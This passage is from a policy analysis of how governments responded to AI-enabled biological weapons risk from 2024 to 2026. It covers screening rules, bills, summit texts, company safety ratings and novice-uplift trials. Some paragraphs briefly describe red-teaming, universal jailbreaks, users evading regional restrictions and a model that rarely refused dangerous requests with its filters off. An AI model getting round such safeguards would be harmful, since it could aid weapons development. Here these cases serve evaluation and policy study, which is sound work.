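### The policies of July and November 2026

The gain-of-function policy restricts laboratory work more than computational work. *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) bans federal funding for work that makes a biological agent more dangerous in any of seven ways, such as helping it spread or evade vaccines, if the consequences for society could be serious. An independent panel must review projects that might fall under the ban. Purely computational work, including the design of new biological agents, remains legal and fundable unless a listed foreign country, institution or person is involved. The ban applies once someone proposes to make the designed organism.

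On AI, the government promised only that the White House science office would convene a group to monitor developments. Nextgov's *White House's new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026) discusses this alongside the administration's Genesis Mission, a programme to speed up science with AI in which biotechnology is a priority. Officials had an economic reason not to restrict the software, and a respectable scientific one, since a design on a computer cannot infect anyone. The American Society for Microbiology objected to the policy's research bans, saying the banned categories were so broad that the country would be less able to respond to outbreaks, according to CIDRAP's *Feds shut down 'dangerous' gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*.

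The screening policy of 5 November is stricter than the 2024 framework it replaced, under which suppliers largely attested to their own compliance. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* describes the main changes. Federally funded life scientists must buy synthetic DNA and RNA, and the benchtop machines that make them, from certified suppliers. Those suppliers must check every order of 50 or more nucleotides, the units of a DNA or RNA sequence, with NIST-verified screening software. They must also verify customers, report suspicious orders and keep records for at least eight years. Benchtop machines may run only jobs that a verified screener has authorised.

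Specialists welcomed the new US policy on synthetic DNA with reservations, according to comments from *Science* reported in *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026). Drew Endy of Stanford called the move from voluntary screening to verification real progress, but doubted that NIST would get the money to do so much work in so little time. Kevin Esvelt of MIT objected that the policy applies only to researchers with federal funding. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins pointed out that it covers new benchtop machines but not the many already in use, and that scientists can alter DNA without ordering any. NTI adds that NIST's duties depend on available funds and that a later president could rewrite the whole policy.

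The Trump administration left the status of its predecessor's remedy uncertain for a year and a half, then produced a stronger one that will not be fully in force until almost three years after the change of government.

### Bills in Congress

Only legislation could bind every seller and outlast a president, but by early December 2026 Congress had passed neither a screening law nor a law on frontier models.

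The leading screening bill is the *Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act of 2026*, which Tom Cotton, a Republican, and Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat, introduced in January. It would order the Commerce Department to regulate gene synthesis. AEI, a conservative think tank, supports the bill in *Why Universal Gene Synthesis Screening Protects American Biotech*, which explains that it would cover every company selling to American customers and include audits and adversarial tests. The Federation of American Scientists (2026) traces part of the bill to the National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology, a congressional advisory body. In early 2024 the commission had doubted whether language models added much to the danger, but it evidently still saw a need for better biosecurity oversight.

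| Measure | Biological content | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14292 (May 2025) | Gain-of-function research; orders a new screening framework | In force, but a president can revoke it |
| AI Action Plan (July 2025) | Screening; tests of frontier models | Statement of policy, no legal force of its own |
| Gain-of-function policy (July 2026) | Funding ban; a group to monitor AI | Executive policy; agencies are writing detailed rules |
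| Screening policy (November 2026) | Certified suppliers for federally funded researchers | Executive policy, taking effect in stages |
| S. 3741 and H.R. 10197 | Screening beyond federally funded research | Proposals |
| H.R. 3029 | NIST standards for DNA synthesis | Proposal |
| S. 4363 | Adds engineered biology to a regular biodefence threat assessment | Proposal |
| Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act (September 2025) | Tests for "weaponization", among other dangers | Proposal |
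| California's SB 53 (September 2025) | Developers must plan for catastrophic risks, including help with biological weapons | State law |

If the federal bills don't pass before this Congress ends on 3 January 2027, they lapse and their sponsors must start again. NTI wants the sponsors of the two broadest screening bills to merge the bills and pass the result early in the next Congress.

Biology is less prominent in the proposals on frontier AI than in the biosecurity bills. Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, who had led the July 2023 hearing at which Dario Amodei warned about bioweapons, introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act in September 2025. It would require developers to submit advanced systems to the Energy Department for testing. Its list of dangers includes loss of control and weaponisation by foreign adversaries or terrorists, so it would cover biological weapons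 without singling them out. A proposed framework that Anthropic published in June 2026 explicitly names biological weapons as the first of four risks (Congressional Research Service, *Artificial Intelligence and Biosecurity Issues*, 2026).

The closest equivalent to the old federal reporting rule is now a California law. It applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, the same threshold as in the 2023 order, and its first example of a catastrophic risk is expert-level help with CBRN weapons.

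Screening has attracted unusually broad support. *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (Hopkins, 2026) attributes its momentum to national security concerns in both parties, biosecurity incidents, and an industry that wants binding rules. The paper also mentions the risk of regulatory capture, in which an industry comes to control the rules written for it. Large DNA companies already screen, so a universal requirement would cost them little and burden their cheaper competitors. AI companies have a similar interest, because screening by DNA sellers would reduce the danger from their models without restricting the models themselves.

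### Institutions, laboratories, donors and companies

If institutional readiness were the right explanation, biology should have lost its place on the agenda when biodefence offices closed. The White House closed several, yet biology still got its own section in the Action Plan. This counts less against the explanation because Gerald Parker, a veteran biodefence official, ran biosecurity at the White House until July 2025, so the offices still had staff when Trump signed the May order and while his aides were drafting the plan. The explanation fits later events better, since the government delivered almost nothing on time after the staff had gone. Standing bodies seem to explain which remedies survived and how fast the government carried them out, but not why biology kept its place on the agenda.

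The emphasis on laboratories fits the pandemic-politics explanation, which predicts it when Republicans take power. The May order also covers biology without cybersecurity, which is hard to explain if officials were only copying someone else's list of AI risks. But the order never mentions AI, so it is poor evidence of concern about AI. The Action Plan does address AI, but it focuses on malicious actors and again pairs biology with cybersecurity. The dispute over COVID-19 probably helped screening indirectly, by giving Republicans their own reason to support a policy inherited from Biden.

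Experts funded by Open Philanthropy were still making policy requests after the change of government, and the Action Plan resembled those requests, but this is weak support for the funding explanation. In March 2025 the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security (2025), a long-standing grantee, asked the new administration to keep the screening framework and to have the AI Safety Institute "or its equivalent" develop biosecurity tests. NTI, another grantee, also asked for stronger screening. The Action Plan included measures on both screening and testing four months later. However, each request was for something the government already did, and Anthropic had also asked for national security testing.

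Access to officials also continued. In June 2025 the Future of Life Institute paid for a Washington meeting of more than 50 experts on AI and biology, described in the Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence and Biological Risks* (2026). The two congressional offices named in that report both belonged to Democrats, who had little influence with a Republican White House, so allies on the right were more useful. The Foundation for American Innovation, a right-leaning think tank, helped organise the open letter of June 2026 in which the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI asked Congress for mandatory screening. The foundation's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026) stresses that security experts from both parties signed the letter. Dean Ball, the main staff drafter of the Action Plan, had joined the think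 tank after leaving the White House.

Donors are still pursuing the same goal. *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain* (Monrad, Janika and Tessa, 2026) gives the 2030 targets of Sentinel Bio, a philanthropic fund: more than 80% of companies that provide synthetic DNA or benchtop machines should screen orders and customers, and 90% of providers should catch dangerous sequences in realistic tests. The funded-advocacy explanation predicts that concern will decline slowly when grants end. Because the money never stopped, the change of government did not really test that prediction. It does count against the stronger claim that the concern depended on the network having friends in the White House.

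The companies never stopped warning either, and the timing of the 2026 revival is consistent with their influence. OpenAI briefed the White House and about half a dozen agencies on biological risk several times, according to the Washington Post, and the screening policy came five months after the chief executives' letter. Biodefence staffing was still thin, so an explanation based on readiness would not have predicted a revival then. But test results were also getting stronger, and officials who followed the evidence would have acted at about the same time. Part of the revival also began outside the companies. Cotton and Klobuchar introduced their bill four months before the letter, drawing on the work of a commission that Congress had set up.

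## The AI summits after Bletchley

Governments held three more AI summits after Bletchley Park, in Seoul in May 2024, Paris in February 2025 and New Delhi in February 2026. In Seoul, ministers described the danger of biological weapons more precisely than anyone had at Bletchley. The Paris and Delhi statements do not mention it. If summits had been keeping AI biological risk on national agendas, attention to it should have fallen after Paris.

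### What governments signed

The Seoul summit produced three texts, collected in the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024). The leaders of ten countries and the EU agreed to a declaration and an annex on scientific cooperation. Neither mentions biology, although the leaders endorsed the G7 code, which lists CBRN risks first. The next day, ministers from 27 countries and the EU signed a longer statement. They recognised that a model could pose "severe risks" if it could "meaningfully assist non-state actors" trying to make, obtain or use chemical or biological weapons. The only other severe risk they described was a model that evades human oversight. Cyber attacks, which the 2023 texts usually mentioned alongside biology, do not appear.

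Arms-control officials probably helped write this wording. The ministers added the weapons' "means of delivery" and cited the treaties banning chemical and biological weapons and a UN Security Council resolution on keeping such weapons from non-state actors. The commitments American companies made in July 2023 contain none of these references.

The ministers also planned to identify the point at which a model's capabilities would make the risk severe, "with the ambition of developing proposals" before the Paris summit. The UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks* put this plan in its first bullet point, with biological and chemical weapons as the example. The ministers' statement covers these weapons in one of its 19 numbered paragraphs.

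The AI Action Summit's *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (2025), issued in Paris, does not follow up the plan and mentions neither thresholds nor weapons of any kind. Its signatories praised the two earlier summits for their work on safety, then promised to keep addressing "the risks of AI to information integrity". A footnote limits the statement to civil uses of AI. According to the footnote, the earlier summits had the same limit, so it cannot explain the change.

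The declaration of the AI Impact Summit (2026) in Delhi does not contain the words "risk" or "safety". It comes closest to either subject in saying that "deepening our understanding of the potential security aspects remains important". The Oman Observer described the tone as cautious and listed "devastating new pathogens" among the fears that the delegates might have addressed.

| Text | Signed by | On biological or CBRN risk | Closest passage |
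|---|---|---|---|
| Seoul leaders' declaration, May 2024 | US, UK and EU | Nothing directly | Support for the G7 code |
| Seoul ministers' statement, May 2024 | US, UK and EU | Chemical and biological weapons as a possible severe risk | A plan to agree thresholds before Paris |
| Paris statement, February 2025 | EU, but not the US or UK | Nothing | Risks to "information integrity" |
| Delhi declaration, February 2026 | US, UK and EU | Nothing | "Potential security aspects" |

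The simplest explanation for the absence of biology from the Paris and Delhi statements is that the hosts never included it. Earlier drafts might have been different, but negotiators do not seem to have traded it away at the last minute. A draft of the Paris statement dated 30 January, published in Transformer's *Leaked*, barely mentioned risks of any kind, and the version that the Council of the European Union sent to national delegations on 7 February does not mention biology either. The Delhi draft of 10 February, in the Council's *AI Impact Summit Declaration* (2026), also omits biology, and its paragraph on security is already in its final form.

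### Why the emphasis changed

The hosts wanted different things. Britain had needed a topic that other international meetings did not already cover. France, with India as co-chair, wanted to talk about jobs, energy and AI projects in the public interest. India then hosted the first of these summits to be held in the Global South and deliberately widened it. According to Brookings, the first summit was a closed event about risks, while India's admitted 300,000 people. Most of the 87 countries that endorsed the Delhi declaration have no company building frontier models, so their governments have more reason to ask for computing power and training than for tests of models they will not see before release.

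Commercial interests also mattered. Perrigo (2026), in *World Leaders Near Declaration on AI, Indian Government Says*, reported that the Paris and Delhi summits were as much trade fairs as diplomatic meetings. Sam Altman, Dario Amodei and Demis Hassabis, the three executives who had talked to Rishi Sunak about existential risk in 2023, spoke mainly about India's opportunities. Amodei suggested that advanced AI might bring the country 25% annual growth, but conceded that the figure might "sound absurd". In Seoul, 16 companies had committed to measure and manage the risks of their frontier models, whereas in Delhi companies made voluntary commitments to share data on how people use AI and to improve its performance in under-represented languages. Fortune (2026) reported that India also used the summit to join an American-led alliance on semiconductor supply chains.

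The third reason was the new administration in Washington. The United States did not sign the Paris statement, warning that regulation could hold back innovation. It endorsed the Delhi declaration a year later, although its delegate, Michael Kratsios, had just said, "We totally reject global governance of AI." Amba Kak of the AI Now Institute, which is critical of the industry, said in remarks carried by Dawn that American support showed the agenda was "AI-industry approved". She may be right about the declaration as a whole, but her argument does not explain why biology in particular had to be dropped, since the Bletchley Declaration was also non-binding and the same administration put a biosecurity section in its own AI Action Plan.

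The later summits mostly reflected what their hosts already cared about, as Britain's had in 2023. This weakens any explanation in which the summits themselves set national priorities.

### Side meetings and scientific reports

Biology became a side topic at the summits. On 11 February 2025, the day of the Paris statement, RAND and the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), both of which have grants from Open Philanthropy, held a workshop on AI and biosecurity alongside the main event. About 25 experts from government, industry and research attended, according to RAND. Attal-Juncqua, Mahoney and colleagues (2025) report in *Biosecurity Governance Across Uncertain Artificial Intelligence Futures* that the participants favoured "if–then" rules, under which a measured capability would trigger a response agreed in advance. In Seoul, ministers from 27 governments had planned to work out something similar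 before the Paris summit.

NTI's experts thought this was not enough. Butchello, who works on its biological programme, wrote before the Delhi summit that AI and biology "still isn't getting the attention it needs" and that governments had turned away from the safety framing of 2023. NTI also supports a forum of specialists. The forum's *Statement on Biosecurity Risks* calls for action by governments and industry, and its signatories include Yoshua Bengio, Jonas Sandbrink, a member of Anthropic's staff and several Chinese scientists. Such a forum can keep specialists in touch when their governments are not discussing the subject, but it cannot bind those governments.

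The summits' scientific report continued to cover biology. Governments had commissioned it at Bletchley, with the UN climate panel as a model. Bengio chaired it and Britain's AI Safety Institute ran its secretariat, according to the AI Security Institute's *Fourth progress report* (2024). The interim edition of May 2024 found no clear current threat from general-purpose models in biology but could not rule out a future one. The first full International AI Safety Report, in January 2025, described tests in which a model sometimes planned the production of biological weapons better than experts with internet access. It added that a real attempt would still require much more skill and resources. The February 2026 edition recorded that several developers had added safeguards because they could not rule out that their new models would help novices.

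The scientists therefore became more worried as the diplomats lost interest. The ministers at Seoul had welcomed the interim report, but neither the Paris statement nor the Delhi declaration mentions the report series. If the evidence alone had determined the summit texts, biology would have become more prominent in them.

### Britain after the summits lost interest

Britain is the best place to look for a decline because its policy was the most closely tied to the summits. Labour also replaced the Conservatives in July 2024, so Sunak, who founded the summits, had left office before the Paris meeting.

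The new government's first relevant step came that October, between Seoul and Paris, with DSIT's *UK screening guidance on synthetic nucleic acids for users and providers* (2024). (DSIT is the science and technology department.) The 2023 Biological Security Strategy had only floated the idea of incentives to check DNA orders. The guidance sets expectations for everyone who sells, resells or uses synthetic DNA in the UK, and for the makers of benchtop synthesisers. Sellers should:

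- verify who their customers are, and ask for updated details at least every 18 months
- screen sequences of 50 nucleotides or longer
- report suspicious orders to the police

The British guidance applies more widely than the American rule of the same year, which covered only federally funded researchers. But it is voluntary, as Vallance (2026) said in *Genetics*, a minister's answer to a parliamentary question. The department commissioned RAND Europe to find out how far sellers and users had adopted it.

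AI has a small part in the guidance. The department names it once in the introduction, as an example of a technology that may worsen the risks of engineering biology, and presents the document as a way to carry out the 2023 strategy. This looks like institutional readiness, with some help from funded experts. CLTR, a think tank that had wanted universal screening since 2021, sits on a DSIT advisory panel, and in January 2026 officials invited it to present its cost-benefit analysis. By August 2026 Britain was planning tighter controls on AI in gene synthesis, according to Berita Harian's *Britain perketat kawalan AI elak senjata biologi* (2026).

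The clearest test came just after the Paris summit, where Britain had refused to sign the statement, saying the text did not deal adequately with national security. Three days later, on 14 February 2025, the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, told the Munich Security Conference that the AI Safety Institute would become the AI Security Institute. The UK government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change* gives three examples of what the institute would study: first chemical and biological weapons, then cyber attacks, then crimes such as fraud and child sexual abuse.

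In *Remarks made by Technology Secretary Peter Kyle at the Munich Security Conference*, Kyle gave several reasons for the new name. He said it matched what most people would expect such a body to do, and that the institute's scientists were not there to rule on free speech or to decide "what counts as bias or discrimination". He also said that businesses would adopt AI only if they trusted it, and that models were becoming more capable in areas that mattered for national security. Ten days later he told Parliament that the name reflected the priorities the team had "always focussed on" (Kyle (2025), in *AI Security Institute*).

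If that is so, the denials about free speech and bias are a little odd, because the institute had never worked mainly on those subjects. Kyle did not say so, but the denials may have been meant for Washington, where the new administration suspected AI safety bodies of censorship and renamed its own institute four months later. There were commercial motives as well, since on the same day he announced an agreement with Anthropic on using its models in public services. Both governments dropped the word "safety" from their institutes' names but kept biological weapons as part of the institutes' work.

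Kyle announced that the institute would work with Dstl, the military laboratory at Porton Down, to assess what frontier models can do in sensitive areas of science. The 2023 taskforce had nobody from Porton Down on its advisory board. The new arrangement gave Britain's biodefence establishment a formal role in testing AI just as biological risk disappeared from the summits.

Later British policy followed the same pattern. Ministers had promised Parliament yearly reports on the Biological Security Strategy, and the UK Government published another in July 2026. In October it announced a new organisation with up to £300 million in backing, according to the Cabinet Office's *Introducing the AI Biosecurity Lab* (2026). Only £100 million of that is government money. OpenAI and Anthropic have committed the rest, mostly as credits for using their models, along with privileged access and technical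 support. The lab will begin with detecting outbreaks and developing vaccines and treatments, so it is more an attempt to use AI for defence than a check on the models. Officials linked the lab to the Biological Security Strategy, and their announcement does not mention the summits.

### Starting, spreading and sustaining a concern

The summit diplomacy explanation predicts that attention to biological risk would fall after Paris, but it did not fall in any of the three jurisdictions. Britain kept biological weapons a priority in its institute's remit. The American AI Action Plan and the EU's code of practice, both from July 2025, gave biological risk a prominent place. The EU had signed the Paris statement five months earlier. The test is imperfect because companies were issuing stronger warnings over the same months, which could have prevented a decline. Still, it shows that the concern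 could persist without support from summit texts.

The AI summits did not start the policy attention to AI biological risk either. The US executive order on AI came before the Bletchley Declaration, and British officials had named biosecurity as a threat two months before the summit.

The summits spread the vocabulary of AI biological risk. The EU's drafters copied wording from the Bletchley Declaration and the G7 code into the AI Act, and through the Seoul statement a description of the danger reached governments that had published little on the subject, such as those of Kenya and Rwanda. Remedies seem to spread differently. Hopkins suggests that American rules on gene synthesis could spread screening abroad without a multilateral agreement, because foreign sellers want access to the American market.

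Defenders of summit diplomacy can answer that its effect lies in institutions rather than communiqués. The American and British institutes both date from the week of Bletchley. In Seoul, leaders agreed to build an international network of such institutes, and AISI was already testing models for chemical and biological capabilities. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) reports that Australia, Canada, China, France, India, Japan and Singapore have since formed similar institutes. Staff hired to test for biological risk will continue that work after national leaders turn to other subjects.

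This is a good argument, and it probably holds for some of the smaller countries. It is weaker for Britain, which had funded the taskforce months before the summit, and weakest for the EU, whose AI Office gets its powers from the AI Act. If it is right, summit diplomacy is also a source of institutional readiness, because a body with staff and a budget then sustains the concern. That staff and budget depend on domestic decisions. The British institute has about 100 employees and £360 million of government backing. The American institute, announced in the same week of 2023, will receive about $10 million this year.

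## Company disclosures and government responses in 2025 and 2026

Governments' closeness to AI companies might explain why biological risk stayed on national agendas after the summits dropped it. Between May 2025 and September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI made three announcements, each available to officials in Washington, London and Brussels on the same day. If closeness matters, the governments with the best access to the companies should have reacted first and most strongly, whereas if officials simply follow the evidence, all three should have reacted at about the same time.

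### What the companies claimed

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 on 22 May 2025 under AI Safety Level 3, a set of stricter safeguards that it had never used before. They included filters for dangerous questions and tighter protection of the model's weights. The company said it could no longer rule out that Opus 4 could help someone with basic technical training obtain a weapon, though it did not claim that the model could do so.

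Part of the evidence was a small trial of novices planning how to acquire a biological weapon. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026), which tabulates studies of this kind, gives an uplift of 2.53 times for Opus 4 and 1.70 times for the smaller Sonnet 4. It also lists an eight-person laboratory trial by Anthropic that found no evidence of uplift. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) confirm that the planning results contributed to the stricter rating, but criticize earlier trials for using samples as small as 8 to 10 people.

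OpenAI applied its own "High" rating for biology on 17 July, when it released ChatGPT agent, a system that could browse the web and operate software by itself. A "High" model is one that could meaningfully help a novice create a known biological or chemical threat. OpenAI said it had no definitive evidence that ChatGPT agent could do this and applied the rating as a precaution. Both companies were therefore reporting that they could no longer show their systems were safe, which is a weaker claim than saying they had measured a danger.

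Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), announced on 10 September 2026, describes five cases in which people used Claude for work that could support biological weapons. Two cases involved research that might make viruses more dangerous, one involved a grant application on how certain viruses evade the immune system, and two involved the computer-aided study or redesign of toxins. The users were working scientists, mostly with links to state programmes or laboratories, who had bypassed the company's regional restrictions. Anthropic did not claim that any of them meant harm. It told The New York Times that it had erred on the side of caution because it could not tell whether the research was legitimate (*Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons*).

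Anthropic's filters worked unevenly across the five cases. In one of the two virus cases, they blocked the grant application. In the other, they limited the researcher to the company's weakest models, where Claude's help was mostly clerical. They allowed most of the work in the remaining three cases because Anthropic had designed them to stop novices from making known weapons. The company also searched 30 days of activity linked to "adversarial state institutions" and found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science. It did not interpret its cases as a sign of imminent biological threats.

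Outsiders can check little of this because Anthropic withheld the countries, institutions and techniques. The report is still a new kind of evidence, because the users it describes were trained people with laboratories, whereas in 2023 the companies had mostly warned about amateurs. Anthropic also said that AI providers can now see aspects of real-world use that governments cannot. If that is right, governments have a further reason to keep close ties with the companies, because chat records may show what other countries' scientists are working on.

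### What the governments did next

| Announcement | United States | United Kingdom | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stricter safeguards for Opus 4, 22 May 2025 | New remit for the testing centre CAISI names biosecurity (June); AI Action Plan includes biosecurity (July) | No new measure apparent that summer | Code of Practice includes CBRN risks (July) |
| OpenAI's "High" rating, 17 July 2025 | Action Plan, six days later; White House misses its August deadline on gene synthesis screening | AISI publishes biology findings (December) | Duties on developers begin (August); Commission proposes the Biotech Act (December) |
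| Anthropic's five cases, 10 September 2026 | New screening policy (5 November) | AI Biosecurity Lab and more money for AISI (24 October) | No new measure on biology apparent by early December |

The 2025 announcements were probably less influential than the table suggests. President Trump had ordered the Action Plan in January, with a deadline in July. The first draft of the EU's code, from November 2024, already listed CBRN risks, and the AI Act had fixed the August date. Officials may have given biology more space because of what the companies said that summer, but the announcements didn't prompt any of these documents.

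The American screening framework is better evidence, and it counts against the company proximity explanation, which predicts that a new alarming report will raise attention within months. Two leading companies issued such reports just before the framework was due, but the White House then let it fall 15 months behind schedule. Staff shortages explain that delay much better than a lack of warnings does.

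The British response in 2026 looks more like a reaction, since it came six weeks after Anthropic's report, but the timing is only limited evidence that the report caused it. Britain took at least four public steps on AI and biology, including this one, in the 23 months from January 2025 to November 2026. If the steps were randomly timed, there would be about a 30% chance of at least one in any given two-month period. A step within two months of the report is therefore at most about three times as likely if the report caused it than if the timing was random. Even this ratio overstates the evidence, because ministers timed the announcement for the Budget, and a deal with two companies over £200 million of support probably took longer than six weeks to negotiate. Ministers could have learned of the cases before the report, though, since Anthropic investigated several of them in May and shared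 findings with authorities it did not name.

The EU's apparent silence after September fits the company proximity explanation and counts against the idea that officials simply follow evidence. However, three months is a short time for the EU to respond, and the Commission already had a code that covers the risk and a proposed law on DNA sales.

### How independent is the newer evidence?

In 2023 governments had almost no evidence of their own to compare with the companies' accounts. AISI changed that in December 2025 with its Frontier AI Trends Report, based on two years of its own tests. According to Digital Watch's *UK report quantifies rapid advances in frontier AI capabilities*, AISI found that models outperformed researchers with doctorates on controlled tests of biological and chemical knowledge and helped non-experts with laboratory-style workflows. Safeguards had also improved. Testers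 needed minutes to find a universal jailbreak, a method of getting past a model's refusals on almost any subject, in one generation of models and several hours in a later one.

AISI shares its results directly with the companies, British officials and allied governments, so the public report is probably a late and partial version of what ministers know. It has also begun to study subjects that the companies seldom raise. AISI's *Can AI coding agents rebuild biological AI tools from a paper?* (2026) tests whether general-purpose systems can reconstruct specialist design tools whose makers have published only part of the method. If they can, restricting access to such tools will provide less protection than their makers hope.

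Researchers outside government have run larger controlled trials. Zhang and colleagues tested people on a computer. The non-profit Active Site ran a laboratory trial, which Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) report in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. The developer Reflection reports the newest trial in its *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026).

| Trial | Participants | Task | Comparison group | Result |
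|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues, February 2026 | 57 novices | Eight sets of biology problems on a computer | Internet only | 4.16 times as accurate with AI |
| Hong and colleagues, February 2026 | 153 novices | Laboratory work over eight weeks | Internet only | 5.2% completed the main tasks with AI, 6.6% without; not statistically significant |
| *Beam Model Technical Report*, November 2026 | 20 novices | Written plan | Another AI model, Kimi K3 | No statistically significant difference |

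Chan and colleagues warn against comparing uplift figures across such different kinds of study, and the computer-based trial shows why. Novices with AI beat experts on three of the four sets that had expert scores. The models often did even better alone, so the novices could have gotten more out of them. Nearly 90% of participants reported little difficulty getting sensitive information despite the safeguards. But ten people without scientific backgrounds answered six of the eight sets, and all participants knew whether they had AI.

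The laboratory trial was more rigorous, but too few people finished its main tasks to show whether AI helped. Four of 77 people with AI finished them, compared with 5 of 76 without it. These results are compatible with AI cutting the success rate by three quarters or more than doubling it. In an analysis they had not planned in advance, Hong and colleagues pooled all the tasks and estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. The group with AI also tended to get further before failing.

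People now disagree about why the novices failed. Many took the result as confirmation that hands-on skill is the real barrier. In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) re-examined the chat logs and notebooks for one task that begins with a purely computational choice. The original analysis had counted 56 people in the AI group as choosing correctly, but they found that only 29 started lab work with a plan that could have worked. Twelve of those 29 succeeded, so the success rate for the practical part may have been as high as 41% instead of 21%. Bad advice from the models was a good part of the problem. Models from 2026 no longer make several of the same mistakes, so a new trial might find more uplift, but nobody has yet published one on that scale.

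Reflection's trial could not support the company's conclusion that neither model offers novices material help, because it had no group using only the internet. It could have tested whether releasing Beam would add to the help people can already get from an available model. The group averages also mean little, because one participant earned about 85% of all the points scored by the Kimi K3 group.

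These studies are more independent of the companies than the 2023 evidence was, but they are not very independent of one another. Staff of SecureBio, a non-profit that has received grants from Open Philanthropy, co-wrote the computer-based study, worked with RAND on the reanalysis of the laboratory trial, and helped AISI build its test of coding agents. Gryphon Scientific played a similar role in the first round of studies. The companies' cooperation also still matters, because the models in the laboratory trial ran without their usual safety filters, which outsiders cannot normally switch off.

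Trials are also slow. Active Site ran its experiment in the summer of 2025 and published the results in February 2026, by which time developers had released newer models. GovAI's *Five lessons from having helped run an AI-Biology RCT* recommends a new trial every six months and identifies a shortage of skilled staff, more than money, as the main obstacle. Outside testers can work faster if they examine a model directly, but then the company sets the timetable. According to SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026), OpenAI gave its testers access on 26 October and received their final report on 13 November, four days before the public release. The testers found that an early version, with its outer filters switched off, rarely refused one type of dangerous request. OpenAI then supplied a version that refused every time. No outside body had a comparable record of changing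 a product in early 2023, though SecureBio still had to wait for OpenAI to give it access.

Self-reporting by companies remains most important as evidence about skilled users, the group in Anthropic's five cases, because the new trials all recruited novices. Companies have started to measure help for professionals in their own tests. *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) describes an OpenAI test in which a model predicts 21 unpublished experimental results supplied by seven academics. In September 2026, Anthropic wrote that its 2025 models had been "well below the threshold" for meaningfully helping a sophisticated user with dangerous research, and that it could no longer give that assurance for its current models. No published trial of experts could confirm or refute either statement.

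### The UK AI Biosecurity Lab

Britain's new lab, announced on 24 October 2026, combines most of the influences that are hard to separate elsewhere. It will be an independent non-profit with a scientific advisory committee, and the Cabinet Office calls it the world's first dedicated AI biosecurity organisation. The only cash so far is £100 million of public money. The companies' contributions, £100 million from OpenAI and up to £100 million from Anthropic, consist of credits, model access and technical support. Google DeepMind will join research projects and may provide models, and Basecamp Research, a British company, will share its biological models.

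The headline figure of £300 million therefore needs to be read with care, because credits are valued at the price the company charges, which is normally more than they cost it to supply, and they can't pay salaries or buy laboratory equipment. Stan (2026), in *UK funds £100m AI biosecurity lab with OpenAI and Anthropic*, points out that the government named no director, site or starting date and did not say how many years its own £100 million must cover. Earlier that month, Nvidia had made a similar offer of computing worth $250 million for British AI safety research.

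The lab belongs to a National AI Biosecurity Initiative that also includes the UK Health Security Agency, the Animal and Plant Health Agency and Dstl at Porton Down. It will advise the medicines regulator on drugs designed with AI. The government also intends to attract philanthropic funding but has not named a donor.

| Explanation | What fits it | Document that would test it |
|---|---|---|
| Institutional readiness | Existing public laboratories are partners, and officials present the lab as part of the Biological Security Strategy | The business case sent to the Treasury, and any earlier request from those laboratories |
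| Company proximity | OpenAI and Anthropic account for up to two thirds of the announced support | The companies' first written offers, and the terms on which they can withdraw access |
| Funded advocacy | The government wants philanthropic money | Dated proposals from donors and from think tanks they support |
| Pandemic politics | Work starts with detecting outbreaks and developing vaccines | Internal papers showing which lessons of COVID-19 officials used to justify the lab |

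The dates on these documents would matter most. If Porton Down or the health agency had asked for such a lab before any company offered credits, readiness would be a strong candidate for the origin, and the companies would look like later contributors. If the idea first appears in a letter from OpenAI or Anthropic, the public laboratories may have joined because ministers wanted them there. A think tank proposal that predates both would favour funded advocacy, provided that officials had used it. Anyone can request such papers under Britain's Freedom of Information Act, but departments can often withhold advice on policy and commercial terms, so a refusal would be weak evidence about who had the idea.

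All four influences could also have been necessary. Without the public laboratories the lab would have few ways to turn research into vaccines, and without the companies it could not use the best models so cheaply. The announcement supports readiness and pandemic politics in one way that the evidence from 2023 did not, because British officials then nearly always mentioned biology together with cyber attacks. 凤凰网's *英国拨款1亿英镑建AI生物安全实验室 OpenAI、Anthropic提供最高2亿英镑模型额度* (2026), a Chinese report based on Bloomberg's, describes biosecurity as the largest item in a package of about £600 million for AI security, with £100 million for the lab and £65 million for countermeasures against pathogens. AISI received a further £120 million. Biology now had its own budget, as one would expect if health and defence officials were now helping to set priorities.

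The companies also gain, because the lab's researchers will build their methods around particular models and may find those models hard to replace. AISI remains responsible for judging whether the models are safe to release, and this is not among the lab's first tasks, so the conflict of interest is smaller than if the companies were funding their own examiner. But the arrangement gives British officials another reason to stay on good terms with two firms whose products they may one day need to restrict.

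### Does evidence of danger now explain the concern?

The simplest explanation, that officials are worried because the evidence has become worrying, is more plausible now than it was in 2023. There is now a large measured effect for work on a computer, a government institute with its own findings, and a record of suspicious use. Specialist opinion has shifted too. *How AI makes biological research more dangerous* (Bettelheim and Owens, 2026) reports a survey of more than 100 national security experts, 70% of whom thought that AI already meaningfully increases the risk of someone developing a biological weapon or will do so within two or three years. Many of them have probably read the same company reports, so the survey is not really separate evidence.

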